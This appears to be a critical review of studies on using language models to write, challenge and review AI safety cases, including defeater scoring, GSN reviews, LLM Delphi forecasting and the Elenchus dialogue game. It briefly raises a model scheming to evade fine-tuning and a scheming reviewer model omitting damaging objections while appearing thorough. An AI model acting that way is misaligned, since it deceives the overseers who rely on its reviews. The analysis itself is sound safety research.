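Each reviewer judged 67% to 73% of the reasons to be specific and reasonable, so GPT-4 could evidently write plausible doubts, but the reviewers didn't agree on which ones were good. Even a perfect score shows only that a doubt is clear and reasonable, not that it would survive investigation or that GPT-4 found the most serious doubts.

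Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's 2025 criticism that "defeaters" had come to mean hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in the reasoning. The CERN example fits this description because a good hazard analysis should already have covered the failure of a monitoring system. Graydon's point suggests that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

The number of defeaters is also a problem. GPT-4 produced about 19 per fragment, and Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to resolve every one. Barrett and colleagues put automatic searches in the first of their three rounds of challenge, where the team attacks its own argument. That seems the right place for them, because the team knows enough to discard weak defeaters quickly.

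### Scoring the doubts by machine

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the scoring. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. One classifier predicted the "what" and "why" scores from these numbers, and a second refined the predictions by checking how closely the defeater's wording matched the claim it attacked and the rest of the argument. They scored "where" with a simple text search for references to particular elements.

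They trained the classifiers on 74 defeaters and tested them on 92 others. The two reviewers had given matching scores to nearly all of the training defeaters, but different scores to most of the test defeaters. The preferred combination of classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.84. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

This result is much weaker than it looks. The 0.84 is well above the figures for each reviewer separately, which range from 0.43 to 0.69, so a prediction seems to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other gives a 2, any prediction except 0 will match one of them. The classifiers also gave the top score in 169 of 184 predictions.

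Rohlinger and colleagues report that the classifiers agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers had picked the test defeaters largely because the reviewers disagreed about them, which made this result easy to achieve. A program that gave every defeater a 2 would be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which doubts to investigate.

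### Judging a whole argument

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review complete GSN arguments. They collected five published cases, about a lane management system, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts trajectories, a pain-relief pump, an instant messaging server and a highly automated driving system. The models reviewed four of these, and the fifth served as a worked example in some of the prompts.

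The four criteria from Kelly's review procedure were comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and criticism and defeat. The models received only a text version of each diagram, so they couldn't check the hazard logs or test records behind it.

Each model reviewed each case on each criterion five times with each of three kinds of prompt, which produced 960 reviews. The models also marked the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average marks were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about which cases deserved which marks. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was below zero in nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, and never above 0.15. So a developer would learn very little from an overall mark given by one of these models.

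Because Yu and colleagues had no reference reviews for comparison, one co-author rated every machine review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. The study therefore doesn't show how often the models agreed with expert reviewers. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and a worked example |
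|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Detailed instructions helped every model. With the basic prompt, the suggestions were often too vague to act on.

The pump case used the label G3 for two different goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second had support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first lacked evidence and suggested what to add. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, apparently because of the shared label. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in one of its reviews, but no model did so consistently.

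The models also missed some unfinished goals and referred to elements that weren't in the diagram. They reported documents as missing when the documents existed but nobody had supplied them. This made their comments on expressive sufficiency particularly unhelpful, though a human reviewer without the documents might well have done the same.

Some of this work doesn't need a language model, since an ordinary program can find every duplicated label and every unsupported goal without reporting false ones. A language model is more useful for objections that depend on meaning. For example, DeepSeek-R1 identified two goals in the Baidu case that relied on the same testing logs, and generated the objection that the argument would fail if the logs didn't cover both design and operation. A reviewer then knows which logs to check. But the objection is conditional, and any argument would fail if its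 evidence were inadequate.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The studies also lack a proper comparison with people, which is harder to excuse. Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman reviewed the research on language models in assurance work in 2025 and concluded that nobody could yet say definitively whether the models can do this work. The studies described here don't change that conclusion, because they measure whether people find the output clear and helpful. A developer needs to know how many real faults a model finds and how many false ones a person must reject.

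### Estimating probabilities

Some claims in a safety case are forecasts, such as that executives would shut down a profitable system within a day. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to such claims using a version of the Delphi method. In the usual method, human experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

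1. Each instance reads the question and gives a probability.
2. A program calculates the average and the spread of the answers.
3. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the process stops. Otherwise every instance sees the results and answers again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average, in which an instance counts for more if its answers varied less between rounds.

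The last step is questionable, because it gives the most influence to instances that ignored the feedback.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All of them had appeared after 1 December 2023 and had since been settled, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The method was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The human forecasters had an advantage, since their final forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news.

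A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which 40. This is a concern here because the method favoured less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters did.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight doubts about the cyber argument. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%. When they repeated the process ten times, the results had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

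They regard this consistency as a benefit, and it does make the figures reproducible. But 50 instances of one model share the same training, so they can all be wrong in the same way. The Metaculus questions also had definite outcomes by fixed dates, while "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, and it isn't clear what would have to happen for 69% to be the right answer. Barrett and colleagues think a panel that combined models and human experts could do much better.

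### Elenchus

Allen (2026) describes a game between a person and a language model in *Elenchus*. The person is the proposer and keeps two lists, one of commitments (statements they assert) and one of denials (statements they reject). The model looks for tensions, which are sets of statements on these lists that nobody could coherently maintain together. Two commitments may be incompatible, for instance, or a commitment may imply something the person has denied. The person can respond in three ways:

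- **Retract:** give up one of the statements.
- **Refine:** reword a statement so that the conflict disappears.
- **Contest:** reject the model's claim that there is a conflict.

A tension stays open until the person retracts, refines or contests. If they retract or refine, the program records that they have accepted the underlying inference. If they contest, the tension comes off the list.

The cyber dialogue contained a conflict of this kind. The developer assumed that the testers had got as much out of the system as a technical non-expert could, but also said the testers had used only basic tools. Under Elenchus, the developer could retract the assumption, refine it to "as much as a non-expert with basic tools could", or contest the tension by saying better tools would make no difference. The move resembles SARM's resolution demand, but here the model checks for conflicts whenever the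 person adds a statement. It could also notice conflicts that depend on meaning, as this one does.

Allen's one case study of Elenchus concerns a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. The respondent was an expert who had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments, had accepted nine inferences, and had retracted one statement. Allen has not reported trying Elenchus on a safety argument.

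Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the people who wrote the standard had documented in a later history of the project. This is encouraging, but those discussions may have been in the model's training data. Allen also says that the study tested whether the game could organise what an expert already knew, not whether it could reveal anything new.

Allen used a reasoning program to test 34 pairs of statements from different challenges, and it could not derive either statement in any pair from the other. He concludes that the design decisions are independent. But the record contains only the inferences that the expert accepted and a rule against asserting and denying the same thing, and the logic is designed not to chain accepted inferences together. The program could hardly have found a link that nobody had discussed. In a safety review, the absence of such a link from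 the record would mean only that nobody had raised it.

A larger problem for safety is that the person has the final say. This makes sense when an expert is setting out their own knowledge, because it keeps the model's mistakes out of the record. But a developer defending a product could use the same power to contest every awkward tension. A version for safety reviews should therefore keep a contested tension open until the developer has given a reason and someone outside the team has accepted it.

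### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

Contesting deals with tensions that the model wrongly reports, but not with those it misses. Allen acknowledges that neither player would notice a conflict beyond the model's training or reasoning ability, because the model can't raise it and so can't prompt the person to think about it.

The danger is greater if a similar model also wrote the argument. Suppose a model overlooks 20% of the serious flaws in a safety case it wrote, and a reviewer also overlooks 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the flaws escape both. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer and overlooks the same flaws, all 20% escape, and the developer can still claim that the case passed a review. Ariane 5's backup computer offered no protection for the same reason, since it ran the same software as the primary and failed from the same error.

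Giving the copies different roles probably won't help much, because a model has the same training whether it answers as a macroeconomist or as a policy analyst. Models from different companies may share less, but they learn from much of the same text. Yu and colleagues' four models showed low agreement on the overall marks they gave, but this isn't evidence that they would catch each other's mistakes, because models that disagree about a mark may still overlook the same flaw.

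None of these studies measures how much the errors overlap. Researchers could plant faults in an argument and compare which ones are missed by the model that wrote it, a copy of that model, another company's model and a human reviewer. Until someone does this, it would be prudent to use a different model for the review, withhold the writing model's reasoning from it, and have people record their own doubts before they read the reviewing model's list.

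A language model that reviews a safety case about itself or a closely related model might have the fault that the case is supposed to rule out. A scheming model could also leave out the most damaging objections on purpose, and its review might still look thorough.

### Fluent cases that nobody understands

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues argue that this may no longer be true, because a model can produce a coherent document without anyone at the company understanding the argument. Pressure to release systems quickly makes this worse by leaving less time for scrutiny. Dialogue games have the same weakness, because a developer and a reviewer who both paste in replies from a model can follow every rule of SARM and finish the game without either of them understanding the argument.

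Barrett and colleagues propose two documents to prevent this. The first, the Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. Among other things, its authors must check whether they achieved coherence by leaving out awkward facts or dissenting opinions.

In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the person who makes the decision claims to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

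Nobody can master every detail of a large safety case, so the decision-maker may rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why it is justified. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption the executive only partly understands, they must come to understand it fully, justify relying on someone else, or not make the decision.

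Barrett and colleagues suggest several ways to test these claims. The decision-maker could explain part of the diagram clearly in their own words, look for the flaw in plausible but illogical machine-written text, or defend the safety case without automated help. The team designed such tests for its hypothetical robotics company but has not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish real understanding from good preparation.

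The last test is close to a dialogue game played without software. A challenger could pick a claim that the decision depends on, ask "why", and follow up on the answer. An executive who can't answer the follow-up might still be right that the system is safe, but would have to admit to relying on someone else's judgement. The challenger could then question that person.
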